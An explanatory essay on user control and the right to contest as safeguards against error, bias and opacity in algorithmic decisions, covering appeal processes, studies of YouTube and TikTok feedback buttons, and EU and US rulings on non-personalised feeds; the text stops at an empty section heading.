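# User control and the right to contest as safeguards in algorithmic decision systems

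## What user control and contestation are, and how they are supposed to reduce harm

User control and contestation are two ways people can act on software that sorts things for them or makes decisions about them. User control is any means for a user to change what a system shows or does, before or after the fact. Contestation means challenging a decision as wrong or unfair and demanding that somebody change it. Technology companies offer control mostly through buttons and settings. Public agencies, insurers and lenders offer contestation through disputes, appeals and reviews. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, includes a right to contest certain automated decisions. Australia's 2019 AI ethics framework lists "contestability" among its eight principles, and Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, knew of no earlier framework that made contestability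 a core principle. The hope is that people who can object will suffer less from a system's errors, biases and opacity.

A man opens a video app and finds clips about dieting for the fourth evening running. A recommender system, which is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees, selected them using signals from him. Some signals are implicit. He watched one such clip to the end on Monday, and the software treats watch time as interest. Others are explicit, meaning that he gives them on purpose, as when he presses "Not interested" under a clip. He may also be able to switch personalisation off. The way these options are presented is called the choice architecture, including their number, wording and placement, and the default, which is the option that applies if he does nothing. If personalisation is the default and the switch is four menus down, he has control in principle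 but may never find the switch.

Suppose a woman is refused a housing benefit through a decision system, which is software that makes or shapes a decision about a person. She is the decision subject. *Challenging the Machine*, a report on government AI (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), gives a hypothetical example of software shaping a decision. A loan officer's rules allow loans only to people with credit scores above 580. When an applicant scores exactly 580, the officer signs the refusal, but the software has already determined the result. The woman refused the housing benefit can appeal, which means formally asking for the decision to be looked at again. If a person with the power to change the result re-examines it, she gets human review. She could instead seek recourse, which means accepting the refusal as correct and finding out what she must change to get a better answer next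 time.

The viewer can object easily and as often as he likes, and nobody can tell him he is mistaken about what he wants to watch. The woman contesting the agency's decision may have only one chance before a deadline, and she has to show that the agency got something wrong.

Researchers disagree about how much "contestable" should cover. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (2025) defines it as having mechanisms that let stakeholders dispute, review and revise automated outcomes, and most people seem to have something like that in mind. Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 submissions to the Australian government's consultation, from banks, universities, software firms and private individuals. They found no consensus on what contestability is, but a majority saw it as a process that starts after the decision, much like the complaints, ombudsmen and courts already used to challenge human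 officials. In *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019), Marco Almada argued for a broader approach, "contestability by design", which requires a means of contesting at every stage of a system's life, so that people can dispute the data and modelling choices before the system makes its first decision.

*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) turned that idea into a framework. It used a systematic literature review to identify five features of a contestable system (built-in safeguards, interactive control, explanations, requests for human review, and tools for outside scrutiny) and six development practices, which range from early impact assessment to third-party oversight. The framework is a useful inventory, but it is not evidence that any of these measures work. According to *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), a later design study, nobody had validated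 the framework.

The means that the man and the woman are likely to meet in practice come down to eight patterns.

| Pattern | When it acts | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback button | After an item appears | Later items in one user's feed |
| Opt-out | Before the system acts, or from the moment of switching off | Whether the system profiles this person at all |
| Topic settings | Before the next items appear | The mix of subjects in one user's feed |
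| Data correction | Before a decision, or between one decision and the next | The facts on file about one person |
| Explanation | Usually after a decision | What the person knows, and so the grounds for an appeal |
| Appeal | After an adverse decision, usually within a deadline | Whether anybody looks again |
| Human review | After an appeal, or before a decision takes effect | The decision, if the reviewer has the power and the information |
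| Outside adjudication | Usually after internal review has failed | The decision, and sometimes the practice behind it |

Only the last of these regularly affects more than one person's feed or file, and even then its reach depends largely on the forum. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2019) uses Australian administrative law as a model. A tribunal that reviews the merits can make a fresh decision. A court on judicial review can consider only whether the process was lawful, and then send the case back. An ombudsman can investigate a fault that affects thousands of cases.

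People can also have one of the eight without having a closely related one. Landau and colleagues counted twelve US states with laws on automated profiling as of March 2024. These laws generally let consumers opt out of profiling used in decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, but none gave consumers a right to challenge the accuracy of an automated decision.

### Error, bias and opacity

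People often name these three harms in one breath, but a safeguard can cure one and leave the others alone.

An error is a decision that the facts and the applicable rule do not support. Landau and colleagues list several sources: the tool may have been trained on inaccurate or irrelevant data, its builders may have translated the law badly, the person's record may be wrong or incomplete, an official may misread a correct output, and a statistical tool will get some cases wrong even when everyone has done their job. Correcting the data would solve the woman's problem if her refusal came from a mistyped income figure, but not if it came from a misreading of the statute. In a feed, error is less clearly defined, since the only standard is what the user would want on reflection.

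Bias is a pattern in which errors or bad outcomes fall more heavily on one group than on another. A biased system may still make correct decisions about most members of the group it disadvantages. Reversing one wrong refusal does not change the pattern, and opting out helps only the person who leaves.

When a system is opaque, people cannot find out that it acted on them, what information it used, or why it produced its result. The school district in Houston, Texas, rated its teachers with a statistical system called EVAAS and ended some of their contracts based on their scores. The company that designed the system withheld the source code and method as trade secrets. According to Lyons and colleagues, the teachers successfully argued in court that they could not "meaningfully challenge" a dismissal with so little information.

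Explanations are a remedy for opacity, and the EU's Court of Justice has held that the main purpose of the GDPR's right to an explanation is to let people contest decisions. But explanations vary in how much they help. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, distinguish faithful explanations, which reveal how a model actually reached its output, from merely plausible ones, which approximate it. Someone with a plausible explanation may spend her whole appeal attacking a factor that barely affected the output. Even a faithful explanation may be of little use to her. Critics speak of a "transparency fallacy" because few litigants or lawyers have the skills to audit a model for mistakes.

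### Why objecting might help

One argument is that people can supply relevant facts about themselves that a system lacks. Any rule built on data uses a limited set of inputs, and *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) points out that the choice of inputs is partly arbitrary. For example, one scoring rule gives applicants with families a higher score and another does not, so the same person may get a loan under one and be turned away under the other. Supplying the missing facts helps only if the reviewer is free to consider them. Landau and colleagues give the example of a benefit that depends on "medical necessity". If the software checks six criteria, the claimant must be able to prove necessity by a seventh, or the review will only repeat the calculation.

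Challenges also expose faults that the operator has missed, and repeated appeals about the same mistake help to diagnose it. Landau and colleagues want agencies to monitor the volume and nature of challenges, and to treat a high rate as a sign that a system may need redesign or even decommissioning. This works only if somebody reviews the appeals together, because an office that handles each one separately will miss the pattern. A low rate of challenges is weak evidence that a system works well, since people also file few appeals when they cannot find the form.

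Contestation is also supposed to give operators a reason to avoid errors. An agency that wrongly refuses a benefit saves the money, and the claimant bears the loss. Law-and-economics scholars, whose view Metikoš and van Domselaar set out, judge a procedure by the sum of two costs, that of wrong decisions and that of running the procedure. An operator mostly bears the second. Successful appeals make it bear some of the first too, and if reversals are frequent and expensive enough, it becomes cheaper to take care at the outset. This incentive depends on how many wrong decisions are overturned. An operator that expects to lose two in every hundred of its wrong refusals has very little reason to change anything.

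Some defenders of appeals take what Metikoš and van Domselaar call the dignitarian view, that a hearing treats the person as a rational, autonomous agent and that denying her one is wrong even when the decision is accurate. American law partly reflects this view. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before officials cut off welfare payments, and said that officials must fit the hearing to the abilities and situation of the person concerned. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it made such rights depend on weighing the private interest at stake, the risk of error and the likely value of extra safeguards against the government's interest, including cost. Because the dignitarian argument doesn't depend on results, it is the hardest of the four to refute with data, but it also cannot show that appeals reduce harm, since an office could hear everyone courteously and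 still correct no errors.

### Why it might not

The most common complaint is burden shifting, which means moving the work of preventing or correcting harm from the system's operator to the people affected. "The onus of contest shouldn't rest solely with victims," the consultancy KPMG's Future AI Forum wrote in one of the submissions that Lyons and colleagues studied. Landau and colleagues describe how people who contest decisions face confusing procedures, heavy paperwork, time away from jobs and children, and too few free lawyers, and how these problems are worst for people on low incomes.

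In Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq argues that giving everyone the same right to appeal could make an algorithm's results less equal. Suppose an algorithm that predicts exam grades favours wealthy schools. Among the students it marks too low, those from richer families will appeal more often. Nobody appeals a grade that is too high, so the inflated grades at the wealthy schools stay in place.

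Much of this burden can be shifted back to the operator. Hirsbrunner, Kleemann and Tahraoui, in *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice*, argue that the operator should have to prove that the decision was fair and complied with the relevant norms. Alfrink and colleagues propose letting representatives act on a person's behalf and replacing forms with live conversation with the decision-maker. These measures would make an appeal much easier to win, but they do less to help people start one. In most schemes, the person who was refused, or someone who has found them and acts on their behalf, must still start the appeal.

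Group bias is a different problem because no one can see it in a single case. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 50 of 1,000 eligible claimants in one neighbourhood and 100 of 1,000 in another. All 150 get the same letter, and a claimant in the second neighbourhood cannot tell from it that her risk was double. An appeal officer who sees only her file cannot tell either.

The best answer is to let people contest decisions together. Alfrink and colleagues suggest publishing appeal cases so that people can compare their treatment and find others in the same position, and *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes several versions of a group right to contest AI systems. This seems right for people with similar complaints, who gain evidence and support from one another, but someone still needs the figures to compare groups, such as the residents of two neighbourhoods.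 Huq concludes that people should have a right to a well-calibrated instrument, which an auditor or ombudsman would enforce, and his argument is the stronger one on bias.

The most worrying objection for designers is that a nominal right to appeal can help a bad system avoid scrutiny. Lyons and colleagues cite a finding by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, that governments resisted oversight and reform by arguing that their ordinary appeals processes would catch any errors. A right to appeal can therefore harm even people who never use it, by delaying an audit that would have helped them.

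Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest decisions in addition to system-wide regulation, and Lyons and colleagues call contestability the "last line of defence". Nobody in this literature proposes appeals as a substitute for testing a system properly, but some governments have used them that way. The criticism that appeals provide an excuse for poor testing therefore applies to the practice, though not to the theory. Counting how many wrong decisions the appeals process corrects would remove that excuse.

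### From a wrong decision to a remedy

Such a count requires following a wrong decision through several steps. In the usual sequence, which Lyons and colleagues reconstruct from the Australian submissions, the person learns of the decision and of the right to contest it, gets an explanation, chooses whether to contest, and goes through a review that ends in a new decision. For measurement, this sequence reduces to four shares.

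*Share of wrong decisions put right = share noticed × share of those appealed × share of those recognised as wrong on review × share of those remedied in time*

A hypothetical agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people. If 80 percent notice that something is wrong and 20 percent of those appeal, there are 160 appeals. Reviewers recognise the error in 70 percent of these, or 112 cases, and the agency pays 90 percent of those people while the money still matters. About 10 percent of the people wrongly refused (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.9) therefore get a timely remedy, and about 900 do not, even though three of the four steps work fairly well.

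The result is the product of the shares, so it cannot exceed the smallest one. Perfect reviewers would raise this agency's figure only from 10 to about 14 percent, while doubling the share of people who appeal would raise it to 20 percent.

Each step can fail in its own way. People may not notice an error because nobody told them a decision had been made, or because they assume that a computer is objective. They may also notice an error and still not appeal. Sarah Myers West surveyed 519 social media users about content moderation. Lyons and colleagues report from that work that 230 had appealed and 245 had chosen not to, some because they did not know how and some because they expected no response. That is a high rate of appeal, but it comes from people willing to fill in a survey on the subject, and it covers correct removals as well as wrong ones.

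Review can fail too. Huq cites research going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, in which adding human judgment to a simple statistical tool tended to produce more mistakes. The finding is well supported, but it concerns people second-guessing predictions in general, not reviewers who have new evidence, such as a pay slip the software never saw. Huq's other warning, that persistent appellants may win reversals of correct decisions, is harder to dismiss. The formula leaves out these mistaken reversals, so a full account would have to subtract them. Reversals can also come too late to prevent most of the harm, as when a housing benefit is restored after the tenant has been evicted.

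The man with the dieting clips faces a looser version of the same sequence. He has to notice that his feed has drifted and find the button. The recommender then has to respond to the press as he intended, and his feed has to change soon enough to matter to him.

Operators seldom publish any of the four shares. They usually publish the appeal rate, which is the share of adverse decisions that people appeal, and the overturn rate, which is the share of appealed decisions that reviewers change wholly or partly in the appellant's favour. Suppose the invented agency also issued 4,000 correct refusals, and 200 of those people appealed and lost. Its appeal rate would be 7.2 percent (360 of 5,000 refusals) and its overturn rate 31 percent (112 of 360 appeals). Nobody could tell from these two rates that about nine in ten of the wrong refusals stand. Finding that out would require checking a sample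 of the refusals that nobody appealed.

Contestation can also lead to system-level correction, an effect the product leaves out. This is a change to the system itself that stops an error found in one case from recurring in others. If the agency responds to appeals only with payments, it will make another thousand wrong refusals next year, but if just one of the 160 appeals leads it to repair a faulty income rule, that may prevent most of them.

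Algorithmic decisions can be corrected even without appeals. In 2020, with exams cancelled because of the pandemic, the British regulator Ofqual graded school leavers by algorithm. According to Pursuit (2021), the University of Melbourne's research magazine, students had no process for appealing their grades. They protested instead, and teachers' assessments replaced the algorithm's grades.

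## Feedback buttons on YouTube and TikTok

The man with the dieting clips can press "Not interested", an option on both YouTube and TikTok. Doing so adds one item to the record the recommender uses to estimate what he will watch next. Whether his feed changes depends on how much weight the recommender gives that item relative to the rest of the record.

### How a press enters the ranking

TikTok explains in outline that its system combines a user's signals into a score for each video, which estimates how likely that user is to interact with it. The highest-scoring videos go into the For You feed, the app's home screen. YouTube says its system learns from over 80 billion signals a day, and names watch history, searches, subscriptions, likes, dislikes and "Not interested" selections among the main ones. YouTube does not publish how much each signal counts.

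Watching produces a signal on every video, but people rarely press feedback buttons. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) looked at 7,601 users of a video service. About 60 percent gave negative feedback on fewer than one in every 1,000 videos they saw, and 96 percent on fewer than one in 100. The options took several taps to reach, and many people probably skipped what they disliked instead.

Suppose each dieting clip the man finishes adds one point to the score of similar clips, and each press of "Not interested" subtracts ten. If he finishes 15 of these clips in a week and presses the button once, the score still rises by five points.

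Pressing a feedback button is also an ambiguous signal. People interviewed for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) used "Not interested" more than any other explicit signal, and they pressed it because a subject bored them, because the post was an advertisement, or because it was badly made. Someone who is tired of cooking therefore sends the same signal as someone who saw one bad cooking video.

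Giving the button more weight would help, but the man does watch the clips, so a score that predicts interaction will correctly predict that he watches them. YouTube added watch time to its signals in 2012 because a click did not show that anyone had watched the video, and it treated longer viewing as a sign that the person found the video more valuable. That inference fails for people who watch things they would rather not. A chronological feed avoids the problem because it does not use the score. YouTube says that it also optimises for satisfaction, but Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thinks the evidence shows that engagement still comes first.

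### Mozilla's experiment with real users

Mozilla's *Does this button work?* (2022) studied 22,722 volunteers who used a browser extension that added a "Stop recommending" button to YouTube videos. The extension randomly assigned each volunteer to one of six groups. In four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube a signal: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel", or a request to remove the video from the watch history. In a control group, the button sent nothing, and the remaining group saw no button. Volunteers in the control group also pressed the button, so they differed from those four groups only in what YouTube received.

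Between December 2021 and June 2022, 6,147 of the volunteers rejected at least one video. Mozilla paired each rejected video with the videos that YouTube later recommended to the same person. A pair counted as a "bad recommendation" if the two videos were too similar under the study's policy, as when someone rejected a list of scary film endings and was then recommended the same channel's list of scary opening scenes. Research assistants judged 44,434 of the 163 million pairs, and a machine-learning model estimated similarity for the rest.

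Mozilla reported its results as the share of bad recommendations that each signal prevented:

*Share prevented = 1 − (bad recommendation rate with the signal ÷ rate in the control group)*

The rates themselves appear in Tubefilter's *Does disliking a video keep it out of your YouTube recommendations?*, which calls them shares of participants, although they are shares of video pairs. In the control group 39 percent of pairs were bad. With "Don't recommend channel" the rate was 22 percent, and 1 − 22/39 is 0.44, close to the 43 percent that Mozilla published. Removal from the watch history brought the rate down to 28 percent and so prevented 29 percent of bad recommendations. "Dislike" and "Not interested" both left it at 35 percent, preventing 12 and 11 percent. (The small mismatches presumably come from rounding.)

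These figures cover "high-risk" pairs, and the assistants mostly judged pairs that an early version of the model had selected, so the figures don't mean that four in ten of YouTube's recommendations were unwelcome. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* puts the bad rate at about 2.3 percent across all recommendations to the control group. If "Don't recommend channel" prevented the same share of bad recommendations across that whole group, it would reduce the number of bad pairs from 23 to 13 in every 1,000.

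The unwanted recommendations that remain can still be tiresome. One participant removed from their watch history a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch. Over the next three months, YouTube recommended about forty similar videos, such as one about a man who drank glowsticks and another about a dad who drank a snow globe. The grandmother also reappeared.

YouTube objected that Mozilla had judged the buttons on something they were not designed to do. Mezha.Media, relaying a report in The Verge, quotes the spokeswoman Elena Hernandez as saying that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", since that could create echo chambers. She said that "Not interested" removes a particular video and "Don't recommend channel" removes a particular channel.

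This objection has some merit, and Mozilla concedes that one press perhaps shouldn't suppress a topic for good. But according to YouTube's help page, the system uses disliked videos "to inform what to avoid recommending in the future", and most people would take that to cover more than the video they disliked. One of Mozilla's results also doesn't depend on judging whether videos are similar. In the control group, 0.4 percent of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video. With "Don't recommend channel", the figure was 0.1 percent, although by YouTube's description it should have been zero. Some participants may have gone back to the channel through a search, but Mozilla doubts that this explains every case.

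The volunteers had chosen to install a tool called RegretsReporter. Random assignment protects the comparison between groups, but people who would never install such a tool may use YouTube differently. The sponsor was not neutral, because its browser, Firefox, competes with Google's Chrome.

Participants also seemed to give feedback more often when it took less effort. Those who had only YouTube's own menus gave feedback about 37 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 80 times for those with the extra one-click button. Habits varied so much that this difference was statistically significant only after Mozilla excluded everyone with more than 50 submissions, which changed the rates to 23 and 50. Excluding people based on the quantity being studied is not ideal, but the ratio was about two to one either way, and a more visible button would be expected to get more use.

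### The opposite ranking from automated accounts

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, tested the same four signals in August 2022, and "Not interested" ranked first instead of last. They used automated accounts, or sock puppets, which are scripts that log in like ordinary users, watch videos and press buttons according to a fixed plan, and record what the site recommends. This method gives researchers control over everything an account does, but the accounts have no tastes of their own and do not behave like any particular person.

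Each account watched 40 videos, for up to 30 minutes each, on one of four topics (alt-right, antitheism, political left, political right). It then carried out one strategy 40 times. For example, an account assigned to "Not interested" loaded the homepage, pressed the button on the first video from its topic, if there was one, and refreshed the page. Five accounts tried each strategy on each topic, and control accounts only refreshed the page.

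| Signal | Mozilla: bad recommendations prevented | Liu and colleagues: average fall in on-topic share of homepage |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 49% |
| Removal from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| "Dislike" | 12% | 45% on watched videos, 30% on recommended ones |
| "Not interested" | 11% | 88% |

The two studies' results are nearly the same for "Don't recommend channel" but differ for everything else. The 88 percent drop for "Not interested" is based on few videos, since each account recorded only its top ten homepage recommendations. Across all four topics, the number of on-topic videos in those accounts fell from about 57 to 7. The drop is still too large to attribute to chance, especially since the on-topic share rose in the accounts that only refreshed.

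The most likely reason for the disagreement is the number of presses and how concentrated they were. Mozilla's participants rejected 30,314 videos over up to seven months, about five for each person who rejected any, on whatever subjects annoyed them. The scripts had 40 chances to press on a single topic within a few hours. If "Not interested" is a weak signal that accumulates, five scattered presses would have little effect compared with dozens on one topic. A channel block should have most of its effect at the first press, which would explain why it scored about the same in both studies. The results for removal from history also fit this explanation, because 40 deletions erased nearly everything the scripted account had watched, whereas a Mozilla volunteer who deleted one video left the rest of a long history in place. Neither study varied the number of presses, so this is a conjecture.

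The scripts that pressed "Not interested" watched nothing between presses, while Mozilla's participants were real users who could reject a video and then watch similar ones. Liu and colleagues raise this as a possible confound, along with participants' use of YouTube's own buttons. Because Mozilla assigned its groups at random, such behaviour should mostly shrink all four effects without changing their order. However, it seems quite possible that continued watching cancels a weak signal more easily than it cancels a channel block, which could change the order.

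The results also depend on how similarity is measured. Mozilla compared pairs of videos, whereas Liu and colleagues labelled whole channels by topic, and a topic covers many channels. In Liu and colleagues' data, channels blocked with "Don't recommend channel" supplied at most 2 percent of the homepage afterwards, but other channels on the same topic still supplied 16 to 24 percent. Near-duplicates of a rejected video often come from the same channel, so Mozilla's measure should make the channel block look more effective. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because "Don't recommend channel" still performed best when Mozilla counted only pairs from different channels.

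The "Not interested" button removed most videos from channels on which the scripts had never pressed it. This is hard to reconcile with Hernandez's statement that the button removes a particular video.

The effects differ in size partly because of where each team looked. Mozilla combined results from the homepage and the sidebar beside a playing video, and found the buttons slightly less effective in the sidebar. Liu and colleagues found that no strategy had a significant effect in the sidebar. They suspect that the video being played largely determines what appears beside it, so a person who wants to see less of a topic there may have to stop watching videos about it.

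Mozilla's figures are probably closer to what an ordinary user gets from pressing the button occasionally, and Liu and colleagues' figures to what a very persistent user could get. In a survey of American adults that accompanied the automated test, 44 percent did not know that "Not interested" existed. Among those who knew of it and had received unwanted recommendations, 83 percent had used it. This suggests that about 46 percent of people with unwanted recommendations have ever pressed the button. If all of them got the 88 percent reduction, and everyone started with the same number of unwanted videos, the total number of unwanted videos would fall by about 41 percent. With Mozilla's 11 percent reduction, it would fall by about 5 percent.

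The respondents rated "Don't recommend channel" at 4.1 out of 5 for effectiveness and "Not interested" at 3.4, although only 35 percent had known that the channel button existed. Their ratings are closer to Mozilla's ranking of the buttons than to the ranking from the automated accounts.

### Cloned accounts on TikTok

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, found a way to give several automated accounts the same viewing history. They recorded the data that one account sent to TikTok as it watched videos, altered the data to appear to come from a new account, and sent it again. TikTok then treated the new account as though it had watched those videos. In a test, the number of cooking videos in the feeds of four such clones was statistically indistinguishable from the number in the original's feed, and far higher than in the feeds of fresh accounts. The team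 could then make accounts with identical histories behave differently and attribute any clear difference in their feeds to that behaviour.

The accounts used the phone app on emulated Android devices. The experiment covered cooking, fitness and sports betting. Cooking and fitness are common topics, while sports betting is rarer. Cooking is mostly harmless, but fitness content can promote unrealistic body standards and sports betting content can feed addiction. A language model, ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, classified each video as on or off topic using its description, hashtags and similar text. Its labels matched those of human raters about 94 to 96 percent of the time, but it missed about a fifth of the cooking videos, so the cooking figures are somewhat low.

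In the first phase, each account searched for its topic, watched 25 of the results, and then went through 200 videos in the For You feed. It watched the on-topic videos to the end and skipped the others within two seconds. On-topic videos came to make up 44.5 percent of the feed for cooking, 44.5 percent for sports betting, and 38 percent for fitness. In accounts that skipped every video, cooking made up 8.5 percent of the feed, and sports betting and fitness made up 1.5 percent each.

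In the second phase, the team cloned these accounts and had the clones signal disinterest over another 200 videos. Some did this implicitly by skipping every video, and others explicitly by watching each on-topic video and then marking it "Not interested", an option users can find in the Share menu or by long-pressing the video.

A preliminary trial on cooking gives the clearest effect sizes. Cooking videos made up 30.5 percent of the feed for clones that kept watching them. The share was 16 percent for clones that skipped them, 47.5 percent lower than for those that kept watching. For clones that pressed "Not interested" on every cooking video they recognised, it was 4.75 percent, or 84.4 percent lower, and not significantly different from the share for an account with no cooking history. That works out at only nine or ten presses per account.

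The explicit accounts had watched those videos before rejecting them, so pressing the button outweighed the viewing. Watch time can still outweigh the button when a person watches many similar videos without pressing it, as most people do.

The main experiment had five runs for each topic. In the third phase, one clone in each pair resumed watching on-topic videos for 200 videos while its twin kept signalling disinterest. Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" when the clone that had resumed watching got significantly more on-topic videos than its twin.

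| Topic | Runs where "Not interested" beat skipping | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

"Not interested" was usually the stronger and longer-lasting signal, but it did not block a topic completely. The relapse counts probably understate how often content returned, because each comparison covered only two accounts and used a strict 99 percent significance level. A rise from 4 to 12 on-topic videos in 200 would not have counted. An account can also watch a topic again only if the feed still contains some of it. This may explain part of the button's advantage, as well as the low count for sports betting, which is already scarce on TikTok.

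Whether a relapse is a failure depends on the person. Someone who starts watching cooking videos again may have changed their mind, and a feed that shows more of them is working as intended. But someone trying to give up gambling needs their earlier refusals to keep working even if they watch one or two gambling videos on a bad evening. The experiment doesn't quite test that case, because its accounts watched every on-topic video they met. It does show that in some runs sustained watching undid up to 200 videos' worth of explicit refusals.

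The scripted accounts never liked, shared or followed anything. They also did not take up a new interest, which might have pushed the unwanted topic out faster. Many TikTok users say that "Not interested" does nothing for them. Kaplan and colleagues do not dispute this, since a statistically significant reduction can still be much smaller than users expect from the button.

### How quickly the findings age

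In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Skurla and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat two earlier studies that had used automated accounts. The work took about nine person-months. The published code for one study lacked essential parts, and the link to the other's code no longer worked. TikTok changed its page structure several times during the work. It also banned 5 of their accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more after it.

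Mosnar and colleagues ran the tests in January and February 2025 and got different results from a 2022 study. The earlier study had found that following a creator influenced the feed most, and that watching a video counted about as much as liking it. In the 2025 tests, watching was the strongest signal. The feeds of two accounts that behaved identically were about 10 percent similar, compared with 35 percent in the earlier study. TikTok may have changed its recommender, but Mosnar and colleagues also found faults in the earlier methods, such as accounts that watched the videos they were supposed to like for less time than the other videos.

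The choice of measure alone could change a finding. Under a strict comparison of hashtags, feeds in different countries were roughly a tenth as similar as feeds within the United States. Under a looser comparison, similarity was about 65 percent between most countries and 80 to 90 percent within the United States.

When they requested their accounts' data from TikTok, the watch histories matched almost exactly, but most of the likes and follows were missing. Ordinary accounts that used only the website had the same gap, while actions in the phone app appeared as expected. An audit on the website could therefore conclude that a button has little effect when TikTok had no record of anyone pressing it. Kaplan and colleagues avoided this problem by using the app, and Mosnar and colleagues did not test "Not interested", so the 2025 results do not contradict the 2026 ones. The cloning method depends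 on undocumented features of TikTok's software, and an update could stop anyone from repeating it.

Mozilla, Liu and colleagues, and Kaplan and colleagues used three different methods on two platforms, and each found that pressing a button reduced related videos in the main feed. The sizes of the reductions they measured are too old or too narrow to show a user which button to press today. The 11 and 88 percent reductions for "Not interested" describe YouTube in 2022, and the 84 percent reduction describes cooking videos on TikTok at a single point in time. YouTube and TikTok could easily settle this by regularly publishing figures from their own records of what people press and what they see afterwards.

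## Switching off the personalised feed

Switching off personalisation goes further than pressing "Not interested", because it stops the app from ordering the feed by its predictions about the user. Platforms mostly switch to either a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts the user follows, newest first, or a feed of popular items that is much the same for everyone in a region. According to Social Media Today, TikTok shows the popular feed to EU users who switch personalisation off.

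The choice of rule matters to the man with the dieting clips. If he follows three dieting creators, a chronological feed will keep showing him their clips until he unfollows them. A feed of regional favourites would drop the clips unless they were popular nearby, but it would also drop the channels he likes.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

Three articles of the EU's Digital Services Act apply to switching off a personalised feed. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer a recommender system that does not rely on profiling. In a complaint about YouTube, EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, explained that this means personal data, such as a record of someone's online behaviour, must not determine what they see or in what order. Under Article 27(3), a platform with more than one option must let users select and change their preference at any time. This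 feature must be "directly and easily accessible" in the part of the interface where the content mainly appears. Article 25 bans dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate people into choices or wear them down.

A platform can comply with all of these articles while starting every user on the profiled feed, as long as the alternative is easy to find and the user's choice stays in effect.

Meta's Facebook and Instagram already had an alternative to the personalised feed before Bits of Freedom sued the company. According to EDRi's *Judge in the Bits of Freedom vs. Meta lawsuit*, this option was hidden behind a logo, users who chose it lost direct access to their messages, and the app went back to the personalised feed every time they opened it.

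Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, sued Meta in September 2025. It used summary proceedings, a fast procedure for provisional orders, because the Netherlands was about to hold a parliamentary election. On 2 October the Amsterdam District Court found that Meta had breached Articles 27(3) and 38. According to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), the court reasoned that selecting the non-profiled feed is a deliberate act, and that users do not choose to undo it by moving to another part of the app. The court also held that making people choose again at every visit leads to "choice fatigue", which it considered contrary to Article 25 as well.

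The court gave Meta two weeks to make each user's choice persist when they moved around the app or closed and reopened it. Meta also had to make the option directly accessible in several named places, including the Facebook homepage and Reels, the short-video section of both platforms. The penalty was €100,000 for each day Meta failed to comply, up to €5 million.

Meta argued that the changes would take six to twelve months and that any order should lapse after the election. If the court had accepted both arguments, Dutch users would have got nothing. Fabbri concludes that Meta did not intend to comply, which goes a little too far, since a company can sincerely think a deadline impossible. But the estimate was much too long, as Meta released the changes to all but about 4 percent of users on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling.

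By the appeal hearing, Meta had withdrawn its objections to the finding of a breach and mostly contested whether the matter was urgent. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Judgment of the multi-member civil chamber of 10 March 2026* upheld the orders and raised the maximum penalty to €10 million. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. At €100,000 a day, the penalty can now keep growing for 100 days instead of 50, so Meta's incentive to comply lasts longer.

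The appeal judges were less demanding about where Meta puts the option. Bits of Freedom argued that people using Instagram on an iPhone could not tell that a small "v" beside the words "For You" led to the other feed. The judges thought the symbol was common enough for users to recognise it as a dropdown menu. They did not rule on the loss of functions, because Bits of Freedom had not attached a claim to it. Dutch users can therefore make a lasting choice of feed, but the orders do not stop Meta from offering fewer functions to those who switch.

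Both rulings are provisional and apply only in the Netherlands. Meta says it will contest the breach in full proceedings, and in May 2026 it took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. It also objected to draft EU data protection guidelines that would stop platforms from collecting or processing personal data for profiling while a user has the non-profiled option on, arguing that neither the Act nor the GDPR contains such a rule. Without one, a platform might stop using a profile to select the feed but continue building it.

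### Instagram's opt-out for American teenagers

In the United States, a similar option is coming through a settlement between Meta and state attorneys general, who had accused the company of failing to protect teenagers adequately. On 26 August 2026 a federal judge entered the settlement as a consent judgment, which a court can enforce. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports payments of up to $17.2 billion over ten years. News From The States notes that Florida, New Mexico and Texas are not part of the settlement.

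Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*, reports that US users aged 13 to 17 are due to get an opt-out from algorithmic recommendations in December 2026. Their Home feed, Reels or both will then show only posts from accounts they follow, in the order of posting. Parents who supervise a teenager's account will be able to make this "Following" feed the default. Teenagers with that default will still be able to open the algorithmic feed, so parents apparently cannot stop them from switching.

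The settlement's two-hour daily limit, overnight lockout and hidden like counts apply automatically, but a teenager or parent has to turn on the chronological feed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US privacy group, calls the feed the settlement's "most significant lever for reducing compulsive use" and criticises the decision to make it opt-in. That criticism is strong only if a chronological feed reduces harm and few teenagers would choose it themselves.

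### What a chronological feed changes

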